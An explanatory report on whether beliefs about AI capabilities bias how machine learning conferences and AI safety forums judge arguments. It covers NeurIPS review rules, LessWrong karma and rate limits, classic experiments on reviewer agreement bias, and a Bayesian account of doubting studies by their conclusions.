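# Do beliefs about AI capabilities bias how research forums judge arguments?

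## What are AI research forums, and what would count as bias in them?

AI research forums are places where people publish arguments about artificial intelligence and other people judge them. Some are machine learning conferences, where appointed reviewers score each paper and more senior researchers accept or reject it. Others are websites where readers vote. Reviewers and voters usually already have opinions about how much AI systems can do, and those opinions may affect how they judge the quality of the work. Rating a study's quality higher because its result matches one's existing beliefs is called the agreement effect.

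Suppose a researcher argues that before 2030, no AI agent will be able to run a mid-sized factory for a year without human help. This is a limit claim, meaning a claim that AI systems cannot do something or will not do it soon. A capability claim is a claim that they can or soon will. The researcher's evidence is 40 runs in a simulated factory, and the agent lost money in 31 of them. An enthusiast, someone who already leans toward capability claims, reads the paper and complains that 40 runs are few, that the simulation is artificial and that the model was already six months old. A skeptic, who leans toward limit claims, finds the design careful and the simulation, if anything, too easy. On a six-point scale, the enthusiast gives the paper a 2 and the skeptic gives it a 5.

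Each remark is reasonable on its own. But suppose the same 40 runs had produced 31 profitable factories, and the skeptic now objected that simulations are artificial while the enthusiast praised the design. Both readers would then be judging the method by whether its result matched their priors, the probabilities they gave the claim before seeing the evidence.

### How conferences judge papers

Two of the largest AI conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions and accepted 5,355, or 27.4%. Many authors withdrew their papers, so the acceptance rate among the 13,763 that reached a decision was about 39%. Roughly 18,000 reviewers wrote about 76,000 reviews. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025)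 reports similar figures, with 5,290 acceptances from 21,575 submissions.

Reviewers do not see the authors' names. In its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS asks them to rate quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4, give an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), and state their confidence. An area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of papers, reads the reviews and the authors' reply, leads a discussion and recommends a decision. Senior area chairs compare decisions across batches, and the program chairs decide the hard cases.

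Reviewers' scores are therefore advisory, and NeurIPS tells area chairs not to focus too much on them. Area chairs can overrule even unanimous reviewers if they justify the decision as thoroughly as a full review. Their judgment "largely determines our program", according to NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle*, an announcement addressed to area chairs. A prior belief about AI capabilities can therefore influence a decision twice, through the reviewers and through the area chair who weighs their reviews. The organizers raise a related concern in the handbook, warning area chairs that unfashionable subjects "should be treated fairly but often aren't". This is an experienced observer's remark, not a measured finding. It also concerns only topics, and a paper on a fashionable topic can still reach an unfashionable conclusion.

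One NeurIPS rule explicitly depends on what readers already believe. Authors may now label a paper "Negative Results", and NeurIPS instructs reviewers to hold such papers to a high bar for significance and originality. The finding must contradict a popular understanding. The guidelines give the example of a proof that a linear classifier, a model that can only separate data with a straight boundary, fails on data with a curved one. The proof would be rigorous, clear and important, but unoriginal, because readers already know the result or would not be surprised by it. Since this rule counts agreement with readers' beliefs against a paper, anyone looking for an agreement effect at NeurIPS would do better to examine the quality score, which concerns soundness, than the overall score, which mixes soundness with surprise.

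### How AI safety forums judge posts

LessWrong, a site founded in 2009 for the study of human reasoning, now hosts a lot of argument about AI. Its team also runs the Alignment Forum, which is for researchers who work on making AI safe, and every Alignment Forum post also appears on LessWrong. The Effective Altruism (EA) Forum serves a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it shares much of its software with LessWrong. This report calls these three sites the AI safety forums. Anyone with an account can judge a post on LessWrong or the EA Forum.

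Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the net total is the item's karma. LessWrong asks users to treat an upvote as "I want to see more of this", which is a broader standard than whether the argument is sound. Users earn karma from everything they write, and more karma gives their votes more weight. According to a table on LessWrong by jimrandomh and other contributors, an ordinary vote is worth 1 point, or 2 once the voter has 1,000 karma. A strong vote, cast by holding the button down, is worth from 1 point for a newcomer to 16 for a user with 500,000 karma. The EA Forum's *Vote strength* page has the same numbers.

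Weighted voting can give a comment a negative score even when most voters liked it. If twelve newcomers upvote a comment and two users with 25,000 karma strongly downvote it, its score is 12 − 20 = −8. EA Forum users disagree about whether this is a fault. In the thread *Vote power should scale with karma*, one user said the gap between a newcomer's strong vote and a veteran's was too wide, and complained that a couple of heavy downvotes can bury a reasonable comment deep in a discussion of animal welfare. Another defended weighted votes as helping to make moderation sustainable, and mostly agreed with the result when a post's score fell below zero.

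Karma also affects what people see. Both front pages rank posts by a mixture of karma and age, so a well-liked post stays near the top for longer. On comments, readers can cast a separate vote on whether they agree. This agreement vote doesn't affect karma or ranking, and is meant to let readers reward a good comment while marking it as wrong. It is uncertain how well readers keep the two votes apart. One user who had run into LessWrong's posting limits suspected that people see a comment marked as wrong and then downvote its karma too.

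Those limits are the most severe consequence of a low score. The moderator who designed them listed the rules as of January 25, 2025 in *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*. Users with less than 5 karma could write three comments a day and two posts a week. At −1 or below, this fell to one comment a day and one post every two weeks. Other limits depended on the votes on a user's last 20 posts and comments. A total of −5 from at least four downvoters limited the user to one comment a day. A total of −30 for the past month, with at least five downvoters and negative karma overall, limited the user to one comment a week. In a later edit, the moderator restricted the escalating limits to users with negative total karma, though the list still shows some without that condition. LessWrong keeps the current rules on its moderation page. The EA Forum's moderators replaced their own limits with LessWrong's,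 as Sarah Cheng of that forum announced.

The minimum number of downvoters is meant to stop one angry opponent from silencing somebody. The designer conceded in the comments under the post that it works imperfectly. People who write a lot collect a few downvoters even when most readers like their work, and after that a single strong downvote may push them past the threshold.

### Believing in AI's abilities and fearing them

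Capability enthusiasm and capability skepticism are beliefs about what AI systems can do. They are separate from beliefs about how much harm those systems will cause, and all four combinations occur. An engineer may expect AI to take over most office work within three years and look forward to it. A colleague with the same forecast may worry about whether anyone will be able to control such systems. Among skeptics, a doctor may think language models are unreliable and be alarmed that hospitals are buying them anyway. An economist may regard AI as one more useful office tool, with modest effects, good or bad.

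Forum posts often reveal only a person's view of AI capabilities or only their view of its dangers. In *Invitation for bets*, an EA Forum user offered to bet against any significant automation of labor by language models in the near term, and confirmed in July 2026 that the offer still stood. The bet expresses skepticism about capabilities in a form others can check, but it doesn't show how dangerous the user thinks AI is.

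The two are easy to confuse on an AI safety forum because many accounts of catastrophe require a very capable system, so a limit claim can sound reassuring. But some limit claims are worrying, such as "AI systems will not learn to report their own reasoning honestly," and some capability claims are comforting, such as "AI systems will soon find and repair software flaws faster than attackers can use them." A reader who downvotes a limit claim might disbelieve it, or might believe it and dislike what looks like complacency. The vote is the same either way, but only the disbelief has to do with capability skepticism or enthusiasm.

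### Judgment, visibility and participation

Suppose that capability claims do better than limit claims at some venue. Readers may be marking down arguments because they doubt the conclusions. Early votes may also play a part by pushing a post up the page, where more people read it. Some of those people may then vote it up partly because others already have, which is called social influence bias. Finally, most of the people who write and vote may be enthusiasts, in which case the site will carry more capability claims even if every reader judges fairly. A skew that comes from who takes part or what gets published is called a selection effect.

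Who participates also determines whether biased judgments cancel out. Suppose 100 readers with equally weighted votes each upvote 60% of the posts they agree with and 40% of those they disagree with. With 50 enthusiasts and 50 skeptics, capability and limit posts both average 50 upvotes. With 70 enthusiasts and 30 skeptics, capability posts average 54 and limit posts 46, even though each reader is as biased as before. Biases are less likely to average out at a conference, where each paper has only a few reviewers. If a paper gets three reviewers at random from the same 70–30 pool, enthusiasts will be in the majority about 78% of the time, and about one paper in three will have no skeptical reviewer. NeurIPS does not assign reviewers at random, since they bid for the papers they want to read.

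On the forums, the three causes reinforce one another. Harsh judgments lower a comment's karma, low karma makes the comment less visible, and enough low karma restricts how often its author may write. LessWrong's moderators also hold newcomers who write about AI to particularly high standards, because so many arrive at once. If newcomers are either more or less skeptical than the regulars, a filter meant for quality will also change the mix of opinion. The posting rules don't mention users' views on AI, so any such effect would be indirect.

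### Keeping the argument fixed

An experiment could isolate judgment by using two versions of a paper with the same question, method, amount of data and prose, but different results and conclusions. The experimenter would first ask readers what they believe, then randomly assign each of them one version to rate privately, without seeing anyone else's score. The psychologist Michael Mahoney tried a similar design on journal reviewers in the 1970s.

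The comparison then takes three subtractions: one within each camp, and one between the two results. Let S be the skeptics' average rating and E the enthusiasts':

agreement effect = (S for the limit version − S for the capability version) − (E for the limit version − E for the capability version)

If skeptics give the limit version 4.5 and the capability version 3.7, while enthusiasts give 3.6 and 4.4, the agreement effect is 0.8 − (−0.8) = 1.6 points. If both camps instead prefer the capability version by 0.8, the agreement effect is zero. Their shared preference would have some other cause, perhaps a positive-result preference, which is a taste for studies that found an effect, whatever the reader believed. Even a large agreement effect would not settle whether readers are making a mistake, since a surprising result sometimes deserves extra doubt.

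A raw difference in votes does not establish bias, because the posts may differ in more than their conclusions. If capability posts on a forum average 60 karma and limit posts average 25, the capability posts may be better argued or written by better-known people, or a few users with heavy votes may account for most of the gap. Users who complain that the forums downvote skeptics could be correct about the votes even if bias is not the cause. Equal averages would not rule out bias either. Skeptics who expect a hostile reception may publish only their strongest arguments. If their excellent limit posts then average 40 karma, the same as middling capability posts, the limit posts are being penalized even though the averages are equal.

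The LessWrong moderator who designed the site's posting limits has described how votes seem to fall, based on daily reading. In the moderator's impression, weak posts usually get somewhat upvoted if they agree with the site's consensus and somewhat downvoted if they oppose it, while strong consensus posts do well and strong contrarian posts often do best. If this is accurate, agreement helps weak arguments and dissent helps strong ones, so an average across all posts could show almost no bias even if both effects are large. However, the moderator's own beliefs could have affected which posts seemed weak, and the consensus covers much more than AI capabilities.

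The experiment would be easier to run properly at a conference. NeurIPS already conducts randomized experiments on its reviewing, with approval from an ethics board, and its reviewers work in private. On a public forum, anyone could compare the two versions, early votes would influence later ones, and one of the two posts would have to report made-up results.

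## Do expert reviewers rate a study higher when they agree with its result?

Expert reviewers usually rate a study higher when they agree with its result, at least in experiments. Researchers typically write up a fictitious study, change its result from one copy to the next, and compare the ratings that experts give each copy. The experts came from psychology, parapsychology and medicine. None of them were judging AI research, so applying the findings to machine learning conferences and AI safety forums is an inference.

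### Five versions of one manuscript

In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about whether rewarding children for an activity can make them lose interest in it. Some argued that a child who earns toys for doing puzzles can lose interest once the toys stop. Most behaviorists, who explain behavior by its rewards and punishments, strongly rejected this. For *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) wrote a short paper reporting a made-up experiment on the question. He asked 75 guest reviewers of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which promoted behaviorist methods, to referee the paper for a forthcoming book. Sixty-seven sent in reviews. Many reviewed it carefully, and one calculated an analysis of variance by hand from the made-up data.

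In the paper, preschool children could do wooden puzzles or look at books. For four weeks, one group earned toys for doing more puzzles, another had the puzzles and books without rewards, and the remaining children had access to neither. After a six-week break, all the children could play freely again, without rewards. If rewards spoil interest, the children who had earned toys should then have neglected the puzzles.

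Every reviewer read the same introduction and method. One group saw results that suited behaviorists, in which the rewarded children stayed interested. Another saw the same graph with the data for the rewarded children and the plain-access children swapped, so that the rewards seemed to do harm. A third group got no results and was told they were still in preparation. The other two groups got ambiguous results, with a discussion that argued either for or against the behaviorist reading. Mahoney scored the ratings from 0 to 6. For recommendations, 0 meant reject, 2 accept with major revisions, 4 accept with minor revisions and 6 accept.

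| Version | Method | Scientific contribution | Recommendation | Noticed an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congenial results | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Uncongenial results | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71.4% |
| No results | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 35.7% |
| Ambiguous results, congenial discussion | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 53.8% |
| Ambiguous results, uncongenial discussion | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 28.6% |

Reviewers rated a word-for-word identical method section 4.2 when the results agreed with their views and 2.4 when they didn't. One reviewer who saw agreeable results called the paper "a very fine study", while another who saw disagreeable results found "so many problems with this paper" that it was hard to know where to begin. Ratings of the topic's relevance, which shouldn't depend on the result, hardly differed (5.2 and 4.9).

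The last column of the table shows how many reviewers caught a typing error that Mahoney had overlooked. The method section described eight children divided into groups of three, which is impossible, and the results then listed twelve children. Three of the 12 reviewers who read congenial results pointed this out, compared with 10 of the 14 who read uncongenial results. The reviewers who got no results could have seen only the first inconsistency.

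Reviewers in the no-results group gave an average recommendation of 3.4, close to the 3.2 from reviewers with congenial results and well above the 1.8 from those with uncongenial ones. The bias apparently came from reviewers marking the paper down for unwelcome results, not from marking it up for welcome ones. The method ratings are less clear, since the no-results group's 3.4 lies about midway between the congenial group's 4.2 and the uncongenial group's 2.4.

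### How much 67 reviews can show

The groups had only 12 to 14 reviewers each, and the reviewers within a group disagreed widely. The gap in method ratings was 1.8 points, but a 95% confidence interval calculated from the published averages and spreads runs from almost zero to about 3.5. The method ratings did not differ significantly in a test across all five groups. The direct comparison between congenial and uncongenial results was significant at the 5% level, and it still counts as evidence because Mahoney had planned it in advance. The results for scientific contribution and the final recommendation are firmer because the test across all groups was also significant, though this was partly because reviewers so disliked ambiguous data.

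The typing error result is statistically fragile. If one more of the 12 reviewers who were given congenial results had noticed the error, the p-value would have risen from about 0.05 to about 0.11. Among reviewers who were given ambiguous results, the pattern was reversed, with 7 of 13 catching the error when the discussion was congenial and only 4 of 14 when it was uncongenial.

Mahoney also inferred the reviewers' beliefs from their connection with the journal, and some of them probably held other views. One reviewer in the no-results group wrote that the paper would merit publication only if the rewarded children's performance got worse, the result Mahoney assumed reviewers would dislike. Boudreau (2026) stresses this problem in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a review of experiments on peer review. If reviewers' opinions varied, they could have preferred either result because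 they agreed with it, and with groups this small, a few unusually harsh reviewers could have produced much of the gap by chance. Reviewers' ratings of the method barely matched one another (0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement), although the reviewers had predicted 0.69. Boudreau treats the experiment as "an important conceptual precursor rather than a precise causal estimate".

That seems about right, but the design has another gap. The formula for the agreement effect in the previous section needs reviewers from two camps, and this experiment had only one. If critics of behaviorism had also preferred the version in which rewards did no harm, agreement could not explain the preference. That version may have looked more plausible to everybody. The design did rule out a general preference for papers that find an effect, because both versions reported an effect of rewards, one good and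 one bad.

### Parapsychologists, skeptics and astrology

*The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (J. J. Koehler, 1993) included people on both sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception (ESP), which includes telepathy. Koehler got addresses from organizations of parapsychologists, who study such abilities, and of skeptics, who generally think they don't exist. Both groups received a description of a ganzfeld experiment, in which one person tries to send an image by thought to another person sitting in a uniform field of light and sound.

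The blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013) reports that Koehler mailed the materials to 195 parapsychologists and 131 skeptics, and that 38% and 30% replied, or about 74 and 39 people. The experiment they read about had either found evidence of telepathy or failed to, and it was either well or badly designed. The designs differed in, for example, how the experimenters randomized the images and kept the sender and receiver apart. The respondents answered nine questions on seven-point scales. Each camp gave higher ratings to the experiments that supported its own view.

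The skeptics favored studies that agreed with them somewhat more than the parapsychologists did, though the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). This is weak evidence, but it counts against the assumption that the camp with mainstream science behind it must judge more fairly. A general preference for positive results can't explain the skeptics' ratings, because it would make the skeptics look less biased and the parapsychologists, who hoped for positive results, look more biased.

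The respondents' written comments were mostly critical, whatever they had read. Skeptics criticized the well-designed experiment less than the poor one, while parapsychologists criticized both equally. The skeptics therefore noticed quality even though the result affected their scores, so a reviewer may identify real flaws and still give a biased rating. Most people on both mailing lists never replied, and those who did may have been the ones who cared most about the dispute.

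Members of a skeptics' society differ from other people in more than their beliefs, for example in their training and the journals they read. Another of Koehler's experiments avoided this problem by creating the beliefs. According to *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998), Koehler gave people weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues and then showed them studies of high or low quality. They rated studies more favorably when the results fitted their new beliefs, especially if those beliefs were strong. No career or friendship depended on these beliefs, so beliefs can apparently affect how people rate evidence even when they have no personal stake in the conclusion.

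Hergovich, Schott and Burger (2010) ran a larger experiment, in which 711 psychologists recruited online each read one short abstract. The abstract described a study that used either astrological factors or the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits, to predict 40 kinds of behavior, such as drinking alcohol or being willing to share money. The study was of low, medium or high quality, and it either confirmed or disconfirmed its hypotheses. This made 12 versions, with about 59 readers each on average. In the high-quality astrology versions, three astrologers had rated the horoscopes of 187 students, while in the low-quality ones, one astrologer had rated 27. The main astrological factors predicted 15 of the 40 behaviors when astrology succeeded and 2 when it failed, which is the number expected by chance at the 5% level.

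The psychologists rated the quality of the research higher when its result fitted their expectations, which here meant when astrology failed. The result affected ratings differently in the Big Five versions, which were about personality. A general preference for studies that failed, or for studies that succeeded, would have affected ratings equally for both subjects.

The abstracts in which astrology succeeded also described further research as promising, and the others described it as fruitless, so readers may have been reacting partly to that advice and not only to the results. The low-quality abstracts also report correlations of 0.29 and below as significant, although with 27 students a correlation has to reach about 0.38 to be significant at the 5% level. The successful astrology version lists more of these impossible results than the unsuccessful one, so a psychologist who noticed them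 would have been right to rate it lower, whatever he or she thought of astrology. But probably few did the calculation while filling in an online questionnaire.

Butzer's *Bias in the evaluation of psychology studies* (2020) varied the field instead of the findings. Fifty people with a background in psychology read an abstract that presented the findings as neuroscience, and another 50 read an almost identical abstract that presented them as parapsychology. Readers of the neuroscience version rated the findings as stronger, more valid and more reliable. Among readers of the parapsychology version, ratings were higher for those who scored higher on transcendentalism, a measure of beliefs and experiences related to parapsychology and consciousness.

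This is weaker evidence for an agreement effect than Koehler's. Changing the label changes what the study claims, but it may also suggest to readers that the study comes from a field with lower standards. The link with readers' own beliefs is a correlation among 50 people, and those who believe in ESP may differ from the rest in other ways, such as how generously they rate studies.

This bias may not require strong opinions like those about the paranormal. Masnick and Zimmerman, in *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, asked 94 participants to state a belief about a study's outcome before they read the report. Participants rated the method more highly when the outcome confirmed their belief. They also found the result more obvious, as one might expect, but they found it more important and interesting too, even though a result they already expected told them little.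 Under the NeurIPS rule on negative results, reviewers should reward findings that contradict a popular understanding. Machine learning reviewers may find that hard if they are like these participants.

### Why an unwelcome argument looks weaker

Much of the later research on how this happens builds on an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979). They recruited 24 students who favored the death penalty and 24 who opposed it, and showed them two fictitious studies, one that found it deters murder and one that did not. One study compared different states, and the other compared murder rates within states before and after they adopted the penalty. For half the students, the experimenters switched which method had produced which result. Students still thought better of the study that supported their view, whichever method it used. According to MacCoun, one supporter of the death penalty praised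 the careful selection of states when the comparison between states showed deterrence, and another complained about the selection when that comparison showed none.

Edwards and Smith, in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (1996), proposed that reading an argument automatically brings related material to mind, including the reader's existing beliefs. In their account, if the conclusion fits those beliefs, the reader rates the argument more or less as it stands. If it doesn't, the reader deliberately searches memory for objections to the premises or conclusion, and whatever turns up affects the rating. The reader therefore rates an unwelcome argument lower, even after considering each objection honestly, because they didn't search for objections to the welcome one.

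They tested this on 54 University of Michigan undergraduates whose opinions they had collected some weeks earlier. Each student read 14 very short arguments, one on each side of seven issues, and rated from 1 to 7 how well the conclusion followed from the premise. One argument was that the death penalty should be abolished because innocent people might die. The opposing argument was that it should be kept because an executed person will never commit another crime. In the instructions, the researchers warned students that agreeing with a conclusion is different from finding an argument strong.

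Despite this warning, students with firm opinions rated arguments against their own side about half as strong as arguments for it on five of the seven issues. They also spent longer reading the opposing arguments on all seven issues, and the difference was significant on the same five. When Edwards and Smith gave them three minutes to write down whatever came to mind about a conclusion, the students generally wrote more thoughts about conclusions they disagreed with, and most of those thoughts were objections.

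These details matter because there are simpler explanations. People may just know more arguments for their own side, so those come to mind more often. But then they should have thought about as much in response to welcome conclusions as unwelcome ones, and they didn't. Unwelcome arguments may also take longer to read because they are less familiar. Edwards and Smith replied that longer reading went with more listed thoughts, and that in another experiment the differences were greatest among people who felt strongly about the issue. Those people also tended to repeat the same objection several times in slightly different words. A long critical review or forum comment may therefore contain fewer separate objections than it seems to.

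The extra checking is a good thing in itself. The mistake that the behaviorist reviewers found was a real one, and the ones who read congenial results should have found it too. If reviewers check unwelcome papers thoroughly and welcome ones lightly, more errors will survive in the welcome papers, even if every criticism anyone makes is correct. (Whether it is reasonable to check surprising results harder is a question for the next section.)

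Ditto and Lopez saw similar behavior in people judging a medical test. MacCoun discusses their experiment, as do Edwards and Smith. Participants took a saliva test for a made-up enzyme deficiency. Those who appeared to have the deficiency waited about 30 seconds longer before accepting that the test was finished, were more than twice as likely to repeat it, and rated it as less accurate. Caution could explain the retesting, since a worrying result is a good reason to test again, but it doesn't explain why these people also judged the deficiency to be less serious and more common than the others did.

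Some of Lord, Ross and Lepper's findings have held up better than others. Reviewing the research up to 1998, MacCoun concluded that people rate evidence higher when it supports their views, but that the effect is reliable mainly among people with extreme views and hard to reproduce among those with moderate views. The Michigan students fit this pattern, since among those with moderate opinions, the link between belief and rating went in the expected direction for all 14 arguments but was statistically significant for only four.

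The original experiment also suggested that the two camps moved further apart after reading the same mixed evidence. MacCoun found the support for this weak. In several later studies, people said their views had become more extreme, but direct measurements did not show it, although one study did find a shift. The research therefore better supports the more modest prediction that AI enthusiasts and skeptics will underrate each other's papers. It does not establish that arguing must drive them further apart.

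More recent experiments with the general public suggest the effect can be large. According to PsyPost's *people struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, researchers deliberately wrote arguments that made little sense on a careful reading, in nearly identical left-leaning and right-leaning versions. Participants gave higher ratings to the version that matched their own politics. PsyPost also reports that in an experiment covering eight political topics, people could tell good arguments from bad ones, but their agreement with an argument affected their rating about three times as much as its quality did.

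That ratio depends on how different the researchers made the good and bad arguments, so it doesn't carry over to other settings. These participants also weren't reviewing papers in their own field. Training might help reviewers judge a method on its merits, but it might also make them better at thinking of objections. The experiments with experts suggest that training at least doesn't remove the effect.

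### The preference for positive results

Reviewers also tend to prefer studies that found a difference, and this preference can look like an agreement effect. A trial that finds no difference between two treatments seems to have failed, even if doctors need to know that the treatments are equally good.

Emerson and colleagues tested whether reviewers at two orthopedic journals favored positive results, in an experiment summarized in the European Association of Science Editors' *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010). They wrote two versions of a clinical trial report that differed only in the main finding, which was either a difference between the treatments or no difference. They randomly assigned 238 reviewers to one version or the other, and 210 returned reviews. Of those who read the positive version, 97.3% recommended publication, compared with 80.0% of those who read the no-difference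 version.

Reviewers also scored the method section higher in the positive version, 8.24 against 7.53, although the wording was identical. According to Science News' *Journal bias*, each version contained five deliberate errors. Reviewers found an average of 0.85 of them in the no-difference version and 0.41 in the positive one. The typing error in the behaviorist paper showed a similar pattern, but with far fewer reviewers. Perhaps more alarming, reviewers of both versions missed more than four of the five errors on average.

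These comparisons don't separate reviewers by what they expected the trial to find. If most of them thought the treatments would differ, some of the gap could be an agreement effect. If most expected no difference, their preference for positive results must have outweighed any agreement effect. The experiment shows that a positive result helped the paper, but not how much of that help came from agreement.

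Elson, Huff and Utz, in *Metascience on Peer Review* (2020), found a smaller preference. While organizing a psychology conference in 2015, they added an invented abstract to the real submissions and gave each of 127 reviewers a version with either a statistically significant or a nonsignificant result. According to Neuroskeptic, in *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?*, the significant version scored about 1 point higher on a 10-point scale (p = 0.039), which the organizers thought was too small a difference to have much effect on which papers were accepted. They also presented the study as either original research or a replication, which made no difference.

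The conference was unusual because its organizers wanted to reform how psychologists publish, and its keynote speaker was Neuroskeptic, a pseudonymous blogger known for writing about this problem. Reviewers there may have been wary of favoring positive results. But abstracts were limited to 300 words, so reviewers had little besides the result to judge. With a full paper, they might have given the result less weight, or those who doubted it might have found more to object to.

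In AI research, the agreement effect and the preference for positive results will often overlap, because a paper showing that a model can do a task usually reports a success, and a paper showing that it can't often reports a failure. Suppose that all readers favor the version they agree with by 0.6 points and positive results by 0.3. Enthusiasts will then prefer the capability version by 0.9 points, while skeptics will prefer the limit version by only 0.3. The enthusiasts will look three times as biased, although both effects are equally strong in each camp. The formula from the previous section gives 0.3 − (−0.9) = 1.2, or 0.6 from each camp, because the preference for positive results cancels out.

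A limit claim can be a positive result. For example, a paper might show that adding one irrelevant sentence to a math problem lowers a model's accuracy by 20 points. Reviewers who favor positive results should like this large effect as much as a record benchmark score. An experiment on AI papers could include limit claims with positive and negative results to see whether skeptics and enthusiasts treat them differently.

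Even a consistent preference among reviewers may not change much of what gets published. In *Unpacking P-Hacking and Publication Bias*, Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues (2023) studied real journal submissions and found that reviewers were more favorable to papers with statistically significant results. But the results already clustered suspiciously around the significance threshold before review, and much of this skew came from authors' choices about what to analyze and submit. Editors, by contrast with reviewers, were more likely to reject papers with marginally significant results without review. Overall, peer review had little effect on the distribution of results. The reviewers' preference is also not as clearly a bias here as it was in the experiments, because real papers with significant results may be better in other ways.

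The table below compares the main experiments.

| Experiment | Design | Sample | Effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahoney | One manuscript with five combinations of results and discussion | 67 reviews from behaviorist referees | Method rated 4.2 with congenial results and 2.4 with uncongenial ones, out of 6 | About 14 reviewers per group, all from one presumed camp |
| Koehler | ESP experiment with good or poor design and positive or negative results | About 74 parapsychologists and 39 skeptics | Each camp favored results that supported it | Most of those invited did not reply |
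| Hergovich, Schott and Burger | Abstracts on astrology or personality, at three levels of quality, with either outcome | 711 psychologists | Higher quality ratings when astrology failed | The abstracts' conclusions changed along with their results |
| Butzer | Almost identical abstracts labeled parapsychology or neuroscience | 100 people with a psychology background | Neuroscience rated stronger, more valid and more reliable | The label changes what the study claims |
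| Edwards and Smith, first experiment | Short arguments on both sides of seven issues | 54 undergraduates | Unwelcome arguments rated about half as strong on five issues | Students judging one-premise arguments, not experts judging papers |
| Emerson and colleagues | Clinical trial with a positive or a no-difference result | 210 journal reviewers | 97.3% and 80.0% recommended publication | Does not separate agreement from a liking for positive results |
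| Elson, Huff and Utz | Conference abstract with a significant or a nonsignificant result | 127 conference reviewers | About 1 point in 10 in favor of significance | Very short abstract and an unusually reform-minded conference |

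## When is it reasonable to doubt a study because of its conclusion?

If a bathroom scale shows that a grown man weighs nine kilograms, he can be sure it is broken without opening it. Readers who doubt a study because of its conclusion can defend themselves in the same way. Studies often go wrong, so a result that is hard to believe is some evidence that this one did. This defense rests on Bayes' rule, the formula for how much new evidence should change a probability. If the defense holds, at least part of the agreement effect is not a mistake.

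Koehler found that parapsychologists and skeptics each preferred experiments that agreed with their beliefs, and defended this kind of judgment in the same paper, *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*. As MacCoun summarizes the argument, people may start from different priors, as long as they judge soundly how strongly the data favor the hypothesis and combine that consistently with their priors. Even Lord, Ross and Lepper, whose death penalty experiment is a standard example of bias, partly agreed. They wrote that "there can be no real quarrel" with people who infer that studies supporting their expectations are the better ones, in a passage Kelly quotes in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008).

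### A worked example

Suppose a paper reports that language models cannot do some task X. Before reading it, an enthusiast puts the probability that this limit is real at 0.2, and a skeptic puts it at 0.8. Both think that 70% of such studies are sound. A sound study always reports the truth, while a flawed one reports a limit half the time, whether or not one exists.

Out of 1,000 papers like this one, the enthusiast expects 700 to be sound and 140 of those to report a limit, because the enthusiast thinks the limit is real in only a fifth of cases. The other 300 would be flawed, and 150 of those would report a limit. Of the 290 papers reporting a limit, 140, or 48%, would therefore be sound. The skeptic expects 560 sound papers and 150 flawed ones to report a limit, so 79% of them would be sound. The two readers should therefore rate the same paper's soundness 31 percentage points apart,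 without either being unfair.

Both should also become more confident that the limit is real, and the enthusiast's confidence should rise more, even though they trust the paper less. The limit is real in 170 of the enthusiast's 290 papers, or 0.59. These are all 140 sound papers and 30 flawed ones that are right by luck. For the skeptic, the limit is real in 680 of 710 papers, or 0.96.

The readers disagree about whether the paper is sound, but they agree about how strong the evidence is. A paper like this reports a limit 85% of the time if the limit is real and 15% of the time if it isn't, so reading it should multiply anyone's odds that the limit is real by about 5.7. A reader's prior may affect the soundness rating, but in this example it should not affect that multiplier.

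### Counting the prior twice

Suppose the enthusiast writes "48% likely to be sound" in the margin. A week later, they use that rating to work out what the paper implies about the limit, as if it were a judgment of the method alone. Their belief in the limit then rises to only 42% instead of 59%. This counts their doubt about the limit twice, because that doubt had already lowered the soundness rating from 70% to 48%.

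| Prior that the limit is real | Chance that the paper is sound | Correct new belief in the limit | Belief if the prior counts twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 48% | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 79% | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The mistake barely changes the skeptic's belief, because 0.96 has little room to rise. But the enthusiast has multiplied the odds by 2.9 and the skeptic by 8.5, so they no longer agree about how strong the evidence is. If the enthusiast repeats the mistake, the enthusiast's belief falls to 0.30, and with enough repetitions it returns to 0.2, its value before the paper.

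Lord, Ross and Lepper described the error slightly differently, as judging evidence by a belief and then using that evidence to support the same belief. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) argues that this can be sound. The skeptic in the example trusts the paper more because of a belief in the limit, then believes in the limit more because of the paper. This is legitimate because both judgments come from a single calculation. Jern and colleagues warn against discarding unwelcome evidence altogether, since even a study that is probably flawed might be right.

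Kelly makes the stronger objection that the order in which people see the evidence should not affect what they end up believing. If readers give less weight to evidence that conflicts with their current opinion, the first paper they read influences them more than it should.

Kelly's objection is right about readers who never go back to the paper that convinced them, but it doesn't rule out rating a surprising paper lower. Suppose a reader starts with a probability of 0.5 that models can't do X, then reads one paper reporting that limit and an equally good one reporting that models can do X. The two papers should cancel out. The first raises the reader's probability to 0.85, so the second looks only 41% likely to be sound. If the reader counts that doubt twice, they finish at 0.70, or at 0.30 if they read the papers in the opposite order. A consistent reader finishes at 0.5 in either order,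 because the second paper also lowers the first paper's chance of being sound from 70% to 41%.

### When evidence may push readers apart

In the example, a paper that reports a limit can never make anyone less confident in the limit. However, Jern and colleagues show that two people can rationally move in opposite directions after reading the same evidence if they disagree about how it came about. In one of their illustrations, two people glance at an unfinished chess game and agree that white is winning. They draw opposite conclusions about which player is better because each thinks a different player has white.

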